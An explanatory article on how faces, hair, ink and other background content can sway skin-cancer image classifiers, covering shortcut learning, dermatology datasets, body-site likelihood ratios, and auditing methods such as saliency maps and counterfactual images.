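# How faces, hair and other background content sway medical image classifiers, and how to test for it

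## Medical image classifiers and how they learn from the background

OpenFlamingo-4B, an open model that takes text and images and answers in text, gives lower malignancy scores to images with a face or scalp in the background than to images of plain skin. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this while looking for the visual features that affect how such models judge skin cancer (*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*).

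A medical image classifier is a program that assigns a diagnosis, or the probability of one, to a picture such as an X-ray or a photograph of a mole. In dermatology, it usually classifies a lesion, meaning a patch of abnormal tissue, as benign or malignant. Everything outside the lesion is background. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) use the same definition in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, counting healthy skin, hair, stuck-on patches and shadows as background. Only some of this material carries medical information, and a classifier has no built-in way of telling which parts do.

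### From pixels to a decision

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, trained a skin cancer model called DeepDerm. It takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers per image. A neural network of this kind multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers until a single number is left. A standard formula then converts that number into a malignancy score between 0 and 1.

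During training, a program compares each score with the known diagnosis and adjusts the network's multipliers to reduce the error. The error depends only on the score and the diagnosis, so it doesn't reflect whether the network based the score on the lesion or on a strand of hair at the edge of the frame.

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, and refer every patient whose lesion scores at or above it.

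A large multimodal model such as OpenFlamingo computes a score differently. It generates text one word or word fragment at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every option in its vocabulary. Janizek and colleagues give the model an image and a sentence that stops just before the diagnosis, then record the probabilities of "benign" and "malignant" as the next word. Suppose the model assigns 0.03 to "malignant" and 0.06 to "benign", with the rest spread over thousands of other words. The malignancy score is 0.03 divided by the sum of the two, 0.09, which is about 0.33.

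Janizek and colleagues use two different measures. When they test their method on artificial shapes, they use the division, with the words "positive" and "negative". For their background tests on skin, they use the log-probability of "malignant" alone, averaged over the fragments if the word is split into several. If a new background halves the probabilities of "malignant" and "benign", to 0.015 and 0.03, the log-probability of "malignant" drops by 0.69 while the score from the division stays at 0.33. So a fall in the log-probability may mean that the model has moved toward "benign", or only that some third word has become more likely.

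### Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and log-odds

Seven invented lesions are enough to define the measures. Three are malignant and score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Four are benign and score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The threshold is 0.5.

Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags. Here it flags two of three, so sensitivity is 0.67. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it does not flag. Here that is three of four, so specificity is 0.75.

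AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. The seven lesions form twelve malignant-benign pairs, and the malignant lesion scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92.

Log-odds express a probability p as the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.2, a score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a score of 0.1 has log-odds of −2.2. The scale suits background effects because independent pieces of evidence add up on it.

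It also shows that a background can do harm without changing the AUC. Suppose all seven lesions are on faces, and a face lowers the log-odds of every score by 1. The malignant scores fall from 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.77, 0.46 and 0.20. Only one cancer now scores above the threshold, so sensitivity halves to 0.33. The AUC stays the same because the lesions are still ranked in the same order.

Something similar happens with real models, though nobody has shown that faces are the cause. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, an earlier version of the DeepDerm study, Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021) tested a second model on a new set of clinical photographs, keeping the threshold that suited its own test images. The AUC on the new set was a poor 0.65, but the model still ranked malignant lesions above benign ones more often than chance would. Sensitivity fell from 0.68 to 0.04 because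 the model called nearly all the lesions benign.

### Clinical photographs, dermoscopic images and the main collections

The details that can sway a model depend first on what the camera captures. Clinical photographs are taken with an ordinary camera or a phone. Depending on the distance, they may show an ear, a hairline or a whole face, as well as a collar, necklace, tattoo, paper label or ink from a doctor's pen.

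A dermoscopic image is taken with a dermatoscope, which the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) describes as a magnifying instrument that removes the reflection from the skin's surface so that deeper layers are visible. The close-up usually leaves no room for a face or a limb, but Bissoto and colleagues list seven kinds of clutter that can appear in it: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022), the annotator of 2,000 real images counted everything from thin blond strands to thick black ones as hair, and marked dense and shaved hair separately. In a clinical photograph, hair can cover an entire scalp. A test for the effect of faces therefore needs clinical photographs, or artificial images that look like them, while a test for stray hairs can use either clinical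 or dermoscopic images.

Five collections supply most of the images in this field.

- The ISIC Archive is the largest. *IMA++* (2025) puts it at over 1.2 million images, of which more than 120,000 are public dermoscopic ones. Researchers mostly work with the subsets from ISIC's yearly competitions, such as the 33,126 images of 2020 that *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) describes. For the 2019 subset, *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) supplies masks that mark dark corners, hair, rulers and ink pixel by pixel.
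- HAM10000 holds 10,015 dermoscopic images from Vienna and Queensland. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, removed pictures with clothing, jewellery or tattoos and kept those with hair on purpose, because hair is what doctors meet in practice.
- The Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy is a teaching collection of over 1,000 cases. According to *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), each case comes with both a clinical and a dermoscopic image, which lets a researcher show a model the same lesion with and without its wider surroundings. As teaching material, it is heavy on difficult cases.
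- Fitzpatrick17k contains 16,577 clinical images of 114 skin conditions. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, took them from two online atlases whose diagnoses are not known to rest on biopsies. The set also has many near-duplicates: *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) keeps only 11,394 images after removing them.
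- DDI, for Diverse Dermatology Images, is the set of 656 clinical photographs that Daneshjou and colleagues assembled at Stanford, 171 of them malignant. Clinic staff took them from about six inches away. Every lesion went to biopsy, so the labels are firm, but the benign lesions are ones that had looked suspicious to a doctor.

Janizek and colleagues used DDI in their skin cancer work. Before releasing the dataset, its makers cropped the images to remove full faces, identifiable tattoos and unique jewellery. Parts of faces and necks remain, but a model's response to a whole face is hard to measure on DDI alone.

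Fitzpatrick17k and DDI label images by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-point scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Doctors devised the scale to record how skin reacts to sun. Its use as a general scale of skin tone is contested, as the review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes, and people apply it inconsistently. When Groh and colleagues checked their annotators against a dermatologist on 312 images, the annotators matched the dermatologist exactly on 25% to 59% of images, depending on the skin type, and came within one point on 71% to 85%. Healthy skin around a lesion is also background, so any comparison of a face with plain skin has to hold skin tone constant to separate the effect of the face from the effect of tone.

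### How hair becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in the patients the model will be used on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that recognises cows on grass but fails on cows at the beach, because grass had been a good enough sign of a cow. It also describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray. By combining the hospital's identity with its pneumonia rate, the detector could predict fairly well without learning much about pneumonia.

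An invented training set of 200 skin images illustrates how a classifier can learn from the background. Hair is visible in 20 of the 100 malignant images and 60 of the 100 benign ones.

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| No hair | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Of the 80 images with hair, 20 (25%) are malignant. Of the 120 without hair, 80 (67%) are malignant. A program that used only the presence of hair, and called every hairless image malignant, would correctly classify 80 of the 100 malignant lesions and 60 of the 100 benign ones. Its sensitivity would be 0.80, its specificity 0.60 and its AUC 0.70.

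A real network would also use the lesion, and hair would then adjust the score. Suppose a lesion's appearance alone gives a 60% chance of cancer, which is 0.41 in log-odds. Hair is a third as common in the malignant images as in the benign ones, so its presence adds the logarithm of one third, −1.10. The total is −0.69, which lowers the score to 0.33. Without hair, the same lesion gains 0.69 and scores 0.75. This calculation assumes that hair and the lesion's appearance are independent within each diagnosis. With a threshold of 0.5, the patient would be referred only if the image showed no hair.

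The usual check is to test the trained model on a random part of the collection that was set aside before training. That part comes from the same source, so hair again appears in about 20% of the malignant images and 60% of the benign ones. The correction for hair is right for these patients, because about a third of the lesions that look like this one and have hair are malignant. A model that ignored hair would do worse, so the test favors models that use the shortcut. A larger sample from the same source would only give more precise estimates of the 20% and the 60%.

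At a new clinic where hair is equally common in malignant and benign images, the lesion's true chance of being malignant is 60% with or without hair, but the model still returns 0.33 when hair is present. The hair-only program's AUC falls to 0.5, which is chance level. If the new clinic reversed the old pattern, with hair in 60% of malignant and 20% of benign images, the program's AUC would be 0.3.

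Geirhos and colleagues write that it is impossible to tell such rules apart on test data with the same distribution as the training data. That is true if one looks only at overall figures such as the AUC. Someone who already suspected hair could pick out the hairy malignant images in the test set and find that the hair-only program misses every one. But people who see only a good overall AUC have no reason to check.

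Skin cancer models perform much worse on images from a new source. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm of the 2019 ISIC competition fell from 82.0% to 58.8% in balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates for each diagnosis, when the test images better reflected the variety of clinical practice. In the 2022 study by Daneshjou and colleagues, DeepDerm's AUC fell from 0.88 on its own test images to 0.56 on DDI. Such drops are a reason to investigate, but they don't identify the cause, and shortcuts don't account for all of the loss here. The varied ISIC images included diagnoses that were absent from training, and DDI has uncommon diseases as well as more dark skin than the older collections. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out the uncommon diseases, DeepDerm's AUC rose only to 0.64, so rarity explains part of its loss but not all of it.

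The pattern in the invented table is also stronger than much of what researchers find. Bissoto and colleagues marked their seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the Interactive Atlas, and found only modest correlations with malignancy. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, however, cites earlier work that found a strong correlation for black frames and ruler marks. Weak cues can still bias a classifier, since a network can combine several of them. Bissoto and colleagues think the bias more probably comes from differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see in the image.

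Companies may publish a large multimodal model but keep its training data private, so outsiders often cannot count how many training images contain hair or faces. Outsiders can then only test the model by changing an image and checking how its score changes.

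## Deciding which background content a classifier may use

A classifier's malignancy score may change when someone moves the same lesion from a back to a face, and that change is not necessarily an error. A lesion on the face is more likely to be some kinds of cancer than a lesion on the back, so doctors also use body site as diagnostic evidence. Before testing a model, somebody has to decide which background content it may use and how much that content should change the score. Otherwise the tester cannot tell whether a change in the score reflects sound use of body site or bias.

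### How often skin cancers occur on the face and scalp

Basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are the common skin cancers in pale-skinned populations. Melanoma is much rarer and more often deadly.

The most useful counts come from *Body site distribution of skin cancer, pre-malignant and common benign pigmented lesions* (Youl, Janda and colleagues, 2011). In that study, 154 general practitioners in Queensland, Australia, recorded the site of the lesions they cut out or biopsied, and the diagnoses came from pathology reports. Among 9,650 lesions, the face accounted for 28% of the basal cell carcinomas, 25% of the squamous cell carcinomas and 11% of the melanomas. The scalp accounted for 1%, 2% and none, respectively.

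These shares vary from place to place. *Anatomic Locations of Procedurally Treated Keratinocyte Carcinomas in the US Medicare Population* (Wehner, Navsaria and colleagues, 2023) used US insurance claims and found 64% of basal cell and 44% of squamous cell carcinomas on the head and neck, according to *Keratinocyte Cancers Most Commonly Located on the Head and Neck* (McNulty, 2024). The Queensland figures are 41% and 36%. The American study counted only cancers that doctors treated with a procedure, which may inflate the share on the head and neck. For melanoma, *Primary cutaneous melanoma of the scalp* reports that 15% of 3,026 patients at one Brazilian institution had the tumour on the head or neck, including 5% on the scalp.

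All of these percentages describe where cancers occur, but the relevant figure for a classifier is the share of facial lesions that are cancer. Youl and colleagues calculate that men have five times as many melanomas per unit area of skin on the face as on the body as a whole, because the face is a small area. Yet only 17 of the 2,306 facial lesions in their study were melanomas (0.7%), compared with 56 of 2,758 on the trunk (2.0%).

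### How far a change of site should move the score

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correct shift. In odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence is its probability if the lesion is malignant divided by its probability if the lesion is not. In Queensland, 26.1% of the malignant lesions and 21.0% of the others were on the face, so the likelihood ratio for a face is 1.24. The trunk had 23.9% of the malignant lesions and 34.7% of the others, which gives a ratio of 0.69. If a lesion were on the face instead of the trunk, its odds of being cancer would be 1.24 / 0.69, or 1.80, times as high.

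Suppose a lesion would score 0.40 on the trunk (odds of 0.67) and 0.55 on the face (odds of 1.20), a shift of +0.59 in log-odds. With a referral threshold of 0.5, the patient should get a referral only if the lesion is on the face. OpenFlamingo-4B's malignancy scores fall when a face or scalp is in view, so they appear to shift in the wrong direction.

The example assumes that malignant lesions look the same on the face as on the trunk, and that benign lesions do too. The factor of 1.80 also depends on what the model is meant to detect and in whom. Every row below comes from counts that Youl and colleagues published.

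| What the model detects | Share on the face | Share on the trunk | Factor for moving from trunk to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three cancers, all lesions | 62% | 47% | 1.80 |
| The same, patients under 50 | 49% | 27% | 2.59 |
| The same, patients 50 and over | 64% | 59% | 1.25 |
| Melanoma, all lesions | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.36 |
| Melanoma, only moles and melanomas | 11% | 5.8% | 2.07 |

For a model that detects only melanoma, the face should lower the score, from 0.40 to 0.19 in the example, because basal and squamous cell carcinomas are common on the face and a melanoma detector must count them as negatives. If the model sees only moles and melanomas, the face should raise the score instead. Both melanoma factors are rough estimates because they depend on 17 facial melanomas. If the lesions are independent, the 95% interval is about 0.2 to 0.6 for the first factor and 1.2 to 3.7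 for the second.

Other collections of mostly pigmented lesions show the same pattern as the last row. In HAM10000, where two thirds of the images show moles, melanomas made up 15% of the lesions on the face and head and 8% of those on the trunk and limbs, according to *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Based Approach for the Classification of Skin* (Jaworek-Korjakowska, Brodzicki and colleagues, 2021). *Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Tumours in a Dermatological Setting* (Ahnlide) reports that doctors at a Swedish clinic removed 3.4 moles and melanomas for each melanoma they found on men's heads and necks, and 7.4 on men's trunks. For women, the figures were 5.8 and 18.9. Someone who judged a mole classifier by the fourth row of the table would therefore mark correct behaviour as backwards.

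How much a face should raise the score also depends on the patient's age. Patients aged 50 and over supplied 83% of the facial lesions but only 63% of those on the trunk, so part of the factor of 1.80 is due to age. If a model has already allowed for age, perhaps from wrinkled skin, a face should raise a score of 0.40 to only 0.45 for an older patient, but to 0.63 for a younger one.

Two choices in the Queensland study also affect the factor. The figures above class actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of sun damage, as not malignant. Counting it with the cancers would raise the factor from 1.80 to about 4.5. Youl and colleagues also left out 1,771 harmless lesions without pigment, such as cysts, warts and skin tags, which people would certainly photograph with a phone app. The base rate also differs between clinics. In AMJ's *Head and Neck Skin Lesions Audit*, 715 of the 965 lesions (74%)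 that a South Wales department removed from the head and neck were malignant, compared with 62% in Queensland.

### What a model gains from knowing the site

A network can identify the body site from a close-up. Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues trained five networks to sort dermoscopic images into three groups: face and head, trunk and limbs, and palms and soles. The best was right 91% of the time. The result for palms and soles is the least certain because the collection had only 295 original images of them, from which the researchers made more by rotating, shearing and zooming.

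Their heatmaps, showing the parts of an image that contribute most to an answer, suggest that the network recognised palms and soles mainly from the skin around the lesion. That skin has ridges, and melanoma there tends to follow them in parallel lines. On the trunk, an irregular brown or black network is a more typical sign of melanoma. The site of a lesion therefore affects both the odds of cancer and which features count as suspicious, and a model that ignored all surrounding skin would lose that information.

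Giving the model the lesion's body site can also reduce false alarms. *Evidence-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Malignant Melanoma* (R. J, Kaushik and Sivaswamy, 2023) tested this on the 33,126 dermoscopic images of the 2020 ISIC competition. From the lesion alone, the network had a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.64. When it also received the patient's other lesions and the body site of each, specificity rose to 0.75 but sensitivity fell to 0.83. With 584 melanomas in the collection, that means roughly 3,600 fewer false alarms but about 35 more missed cancers. Part of this change comes from the threshold, which the researchers set separately for each version. The AUC rose only from 0.84 to 0.86.

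More information did not always help. When R J and colleagues added age and sex to the other inputs, specificity dropped back to 0.68 and sensitivity recovered to 0.88. They attributed the disappointing result to an uneven distribution of melanomas between men and women in the data.

Pathirana, Munasinghe and Alwis (2026) report in *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* that a model given the image, age, sex and body site outperforms one given the image alone. They trained and tested on HAM10000, so some of the gain may come from that dataset's particular mix of body sites and diagnoses.

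Both models receive the site as a separate entry in the patient's data. A clinic can check and correct that entry. A face in the photograph also indicates the site, but together with age, sex, skin tone and camera distance, and it is hard to limit the model to using only one of these.

A doctor may also adjust for background content that the score already takes into account. If the model gives a facial lesion 0.55 after allowing for the face, a doctor who allows for it again, by the same factor of 1.80, arrives at 0.68. If doctors will make that adjustment themselves, the model should leave it out, or its makers should state that the score already includes it.

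### Cues that stand in for something else

Pen marks in an image can be correlated with cancer without causing it. Somebody at the hospital drew them, perhaps to show where to cut. Bissoto (2024), in *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, recommends drawing a diagram of such causes before trying to remove a bias. In Bissoto's diagram, the disease produces the features of the lesion, while the hospital's way of taking pictures produces the artifacts. The two become correlated when hospitals with different procedures contribute different mixes of patients to a dataset. That correlation can fail at a new hospital that uses pen marks differently.

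Results from the 2019 ISIC competition fit this account. The algorithms' average sensitivity for melanoma was 0.70, but only 0.53 for melanomas with pen marks. In the training images, pen marks had been more common around actinic keratoses and basal cell carcinomas. On palms and soles, where a larger share of the training lesions were melanomas, sensitivity was 0.80. Bissoto calls that performance inflated. A lesion's location on the palms or soles is a legitimate clue, unlike ink, but the weight a model gives it still depends on which lesions hospitals happened to submit.

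It is harder to decide whether a classifier may use patient characteristics than whether it may use ink. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, argue that a model may justifiably use age, sex or race when these correlate with disease risk in the patients it will serve. Melanoma is more common in lighter skin, for example, and ignoring that could make diagnosis worse. But they also warn that shortcuts tend to increase errors in unusual patients, such as people with melanoma in dark skin. Even a model that uses base rates correctly will make some errors of this kind. If it lowers scores for lesions on the trunk, some cancers there will fall below the threshold.

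Finding that a network can recognise a face, a sex or a body site also does not settle whether its diagnosis depends on it. Brown and colleagues trained models to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and measured how well the patient's age could be predicted from the models' internal features. They then compared models that allowed about equally accurate predictions, with a typical error of about nine years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when the training data had no age difference between patients with and without fluid, and by 47% when the patients with fluid were 11 years older on average.

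### Hair, sex and melanoma

In *Discovering mechanisms underlying medical AI prediction of protected attributes*, Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict a patient's sex from a dermoscopic image alone. They used 45,924 ISIC images for training and 23,461 from other collection sites for testing. Over five training runs, the mean AUC on the new sites was 0.78. The concern is that a melanoma classifier could learn the same information without being trained to.

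The researchers identified seven possible cues. They took age from the patients' records, where men were overrepresented among the older patients. They found hair and stickers by comparing clusters of similar images, and redness, rulers, pigmentation and gel by generating altered images. They then measured how much of the performance each cue explained, using a method they call "removal via balancing". It weights each test image by 1 divided by the probability of the patient's sex given the cue, which removes the cue's connection with sex from the test set without editing any image.

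In a hypothetical test set of 100 women and 100 men, hair is visible in 20 of the women's images and 60 of the men's.

| Group | Images | Probability of this sex, given hair or no hair | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hair | 20 | 20/80 = 0.25 | 4 | 80 |
| Men, hair | 60 | 60/80 = 0.75 | 1.33 | 80 |
| Women, no hair | 80 | 80/120 = 0.67 | 1.5 | 120 |
| Men, no hair | 40 | 40/120 = 0.33 | 3 | 120 |

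After weighting, hair appears in 80 of 200 images for each sex and no longer helps to tell them apart. A program that used only hair would fall from an AUC of 0.70 to 0.50. The share of performance that a cue explains is the fall in AUC divided by the largest possible fall:

(original AUC − balanced AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5)

Hair explains 100% of the hair-only program's performance. For the real networks, it explained about 37% of performance, which corresponds to a fall in AUC from 0.78 to about 0.68. All seven cues together explained about 44%, leaving more than half unexplained.

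The 37% could be too high or too low as a measure of hair's effect. Balancing also removes part of the effect of anything that goes with hair, which could inflate the figure. If hairy images more often show chests, for instance, some of the effect of body site disappears too. Gadgil and colleagues caution that the method does not establish causes. The figure could also be too low, because they labelled hair by hand in 1,000 test images and had a second network label the rest, and that network's mistakes would leave some of the hair information in place. Only two test images had stickers, and a cue that rare will seem unimportant whatever the classifier learned about it.

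To test whether using a patient's sex could harm diagnosis, Gadgil and colleagues trained other networks to separate melanoma from benign lesions that resemble it. They chose training images in which sex predicted melanoma, and test images from other sites in which the relationship was reversed. They measured the relationship's strength with the odds ratio, which is the odds of melanoma in women's images divided by the odds in men's. Performance stayed high on validation images with the same relationship as the training set, and improved as the relationship grew stronger, but it fell on the reversed test sets. With an odds ratio of 0.5 in training and 2 in testing, the AUC was 6% lower than with no relationship in either. Performance collapsed when sex predicted melanoma perfectly in training and the test set reversed this.

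Reversals also occur in real data. Across sources in the ISIC Archive, the odds ratio ranged from 0.475 to 1.185. If a lesion should score 0.50 in a man, a model that had learned the lowest ratio would score the same lesion 0.32 in a woman, but the correct score at the source with the highest ratio would be 0.54. That difference is enough to change a decision near the threshold. But the odds ratio varies by a factor of 2.5 across these sources, compared with 4 in the experiment that reduced AUC by 6%, so the average loss between real hospitals for sex alone is probably smaller than 6%.

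### Three questions about a cue

Someone who has to decide whether a model may use a cue can ask the following questions in order.

1. **Is the cue tied to the disease, through its causes or through known patterns of who gets it and where?** Body site passes, because sun exposure and the type of skin differ between sites. Rulers, ink and stickers fail: they reflect what staff did before taking the picture. Hair has no such tie of its own that would justify a large shift, but it can stand in for sex, age or site. If one of those is the real reason for using hair, it is better to record it directly.

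2. **Does the tie hold where the model will be used?** Among Black patients in Johannesburg, *Skin cancer risk factors among Black South Africans* reports, 59% of women's melanomas and 68% of men's were on the lower limbs. Site weights from Queensland would mislead a model there. Sex is unstable for another reason. R J and colleagues note that women have more melanoma before the age of 50 and men have more after it, so a clinic's age mix can reverse the relationship. Small local samples can mislead too. In *The incidence and body site of skin cancers in the population groups*, a study from Kazakhstan, the head and neck had 34% of the melanomas in one population group and 16% in another. With only 77 patients, the difference in body sites between the groups was not statistically significant.

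3. **Is the shift the right size and in the right direction?** The tester works out the expected shift from local counts, for the same diagnoses and age groups that the model will meet, and compares it with the measured one. If the expected shift is +0.59 in log-odds, a measured shift of +2 is far too large, since it multiplies the odds by more than seven. A shift of −0.4 goes the wrong way. A shift of zero means that the model wastes some evidence, but it will not carry one hospital's habits to another. The comparison needs a score that converts to odds. The log-probability of the single word "malignant" does not, so for a large multimodal model the tester also has to record the probability of "benign".

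Many clinics will not have good enough counts to answer the third question. They can aim for a classifier whose output does not change with the background, and add the body site as a separate input once they have the figures to set its weight.

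## Finding the background cues a model responds to

A photograph of a mole may also contain a collar, a hairline, a ring of ink and a yellow cast from a lamp, and any of them could change the malignancy score. Testing each one takes work, so the tester first needs a list of likely cues.

DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, sorts the tools for finding the cues a model responds to into three families. Saliency maps mark the pixels that most affected the model's answer. Concept methods measure the effect of a named feature, such as hair. Counterfactual images are versions of a picture altered to show what changes would lead the model to a different answer.

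### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a copy of the image, coloured by how much each pixel or region contributed to the model's answer. One way to make it is to cover part of the image and measure how much the score changes. If covering a patch of forehead lowers the malignancy score from 0.60 to 0.52, that patch gets a value of 0.08. Another is to calculate the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker.

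In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) tried three kinds of saliency map on skin cancer classifiers.

- **Expected Gradients** compares the image x with other images x′ from the same collection. The importance of pixel i is the average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f is the score and the gradient comes from a random point on the way from x′ to x. Simpler gradient methods tend to miss dark areas, which is a serious fault when most melanomas are darker than the skin around them.
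- **KernelSHAP** replaces random combinations of patches with the image's mean colour. It then divides the change in score among the patches by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. With 100,000 combinations, one image took about an hour on a graphics card.
- **GradCAM** works on a late layer of the network, where each activation still corresponds to a rough area of the image. It multiplies each activation by its effect on the score, adds up the products for each area and discards negative totals.

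The researchers learned little from the maps. A classifier seemed to focus on the lesion, but even that finding depended on the kind of map they used.

GradCAM misses a face that lowers the malignancy score, because the face produces negative totals, which GradCAM discards. To have any chance of finding the face, the tester would have to run GradCAM again for the benign answer.

The other two kinds keep negative values but can still miss a face. Suppose a face lowers the score by 0.20, and the model detects a face from any one of four parts: an eye, the nose, the mouth or an ear. Covering only one part doesn't change the score, because the model still detects the face from the other three, so a map made by covering one patch at a time is blank over the face. KernelSHAP covers patches in combination and would give each part a value of −0.05. But if the cue were spread evenly over 100 patches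 of cheek, jaw and hairline, each would get −0.002, which is too small to see next to a lesion patch with a value of 0.10.

Heatmaps show where an important feature is but usually not what it is, as Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) note in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. A highlighted cheek could mean that the model responds to faces, redness, skin tone or a shadow. Su-In Lee, who co-led the DeGrave study, says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that saliency maps are good enough for many purposes but don't suit dermatology, where features overlap and differ in texture and tone.

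People also tend to look at very few maps. DeGrave notes that groups who built COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays each published only one to three. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* warns of confirmation bias, in which someone who expects the model to use the lesion takes colour near the lesion as confirmation.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) turns saliency maps into a test over a whole dataset by comparing three networks. The audited network learned a diagnosis from data in which the patient's sex predicted it. A reference network learned the same diagnosis from balanced data, and a third network learned to predict sex. For each network, the researchers divide every saliency map into the same regions, rank the regions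 by importance and take each region's median rank over all the test images. If the audited network's ranking resembles the sex network's more than the reference network can explain, the audited network is probably using features linked to sex.

A partial correlation measures the resemblance. On chest X-rays, where all but 50 of 10,000 training images followed the link between sex and diagnosis, the correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92. It fell towards zero as the training data became more balanced. The method assumes that a given region shows roughly the same thing in every image. This is reasonable for chest X-rays, but less so for clinical photographs, where a face can fill the frame or appear at its edge. The tester also has to label the suspected attribute beforehand, so the method is better for checking a suspected attribute than for discovering new ones.

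Saliency maps are still a sensible way to find small, localized cues, such as a ruler, a sticker or a text marker in the corner of an X-ray.

### Counterfactual images

A program might take a picture that the classifier scores at 0.60 and generate two versions, one that scores 0.05 and another that scores 0.95. A person then compares the two versions, and any difference between them may be a cue the classifier responds to. Unlike a saliency map, the comparison can reveal a change of colour or texture over the whole image.

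The largest use of this approach in dermatology is an audit of five classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues. It was posted as a preprint in May 2023 and published online in a journal that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. The journal issue followed in 2025.

| Classifier | What it is | Intended images | Where hair was among its ten most frequent differences |
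|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic model | Clinical and dermoscopic | Clinical photographs |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model; a later version has European approval | Clinical | Dermoscopic images |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Clinical | Neither |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app | Clinical | Clinical photographs |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller remake of the winner of the 2020 ISIC competition | Dermoscopic | Dermoscopic images |

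The researchers extracted the two apps' networks from their Android installation files, which shows that outsiders can sometimes audit a commercial product without its maker's help. The developers of several other models declined to share them.

#### How the generator learns what to change

The generator is a network G(x, c) that takes an image x and a target c from 0 to 9. Each target stands for a band of scores, with its centre at c/10 + 0.05, so c = 9 asks for a version that scores about 0.95. Training reduces the sum

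L = L_real + 3 × L_same + L_score

L_score is large when the classifier's score for the new image is far from the target. L_same is large when the generator cannot reproduce the original image, either directly or by converting an altered version back. L_real is large when a second network, the discriminator, can tell the generated images from real photographs.

The factor of 3 is a compromise. The technique's inventors suggested 100, but DeGrave and colleagues lowered it step by step until people could see the differences.

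A generator of this kind can also change things that the classifier doesn't use. In the original technique, the discriminator compared a generated "malignant" image with real images that the classifier scored as malignant, so the generator could do well by copying anything those images had in common. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to compare generated images with real images of every score.

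To test the change, they trained a classifier on images without red dots, so a dot was unlikely to affect its predictions. They then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator. The original technique altered the dot along with the lesion, which would have led readers to suspect that the classifier responded to red dots. The new version left the dot unchanged.

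#### What the dermatologists did

DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two collections: 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC and 889 clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. They didn't train any on DDI, which had only 282 suitable images.

The researchers kept a pair of images only if the classifier put the two on opposite sides of its threshold and neither dermatologist saw obvious flaws. An original also had to pass for all five classifiers. Ninety-two clinical photographs did, and the researchers used 100 dermoscopic images to have a similar number. Each of these 192 originals has one pair per classifier, which makes 960 pairs.

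Two dermatologists read the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which image was the "malignant" one. For each pair, they first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then listed every difference they could see. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the researchers grouped those descriptions into a menu for the rest. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so reading all of them would take each dermatologist roughly 24 hours.

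The researchers then counted how often the readers noted each difference and in which direction. They assigned a difference a direction only if readers noted one direction at least twice as often as the other. With 100 originals and two readers, each classifier has 200 readings. If readers noted more hair in the benign image in 30 readings and more in the malignant image in 10, hair would count as a benign sign.

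#### Hair, pink skin and dark skin

The most common difference for every classifier was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also use. But the readers found many differences in the background too, including brown spots, redness, skin grooves and hair.

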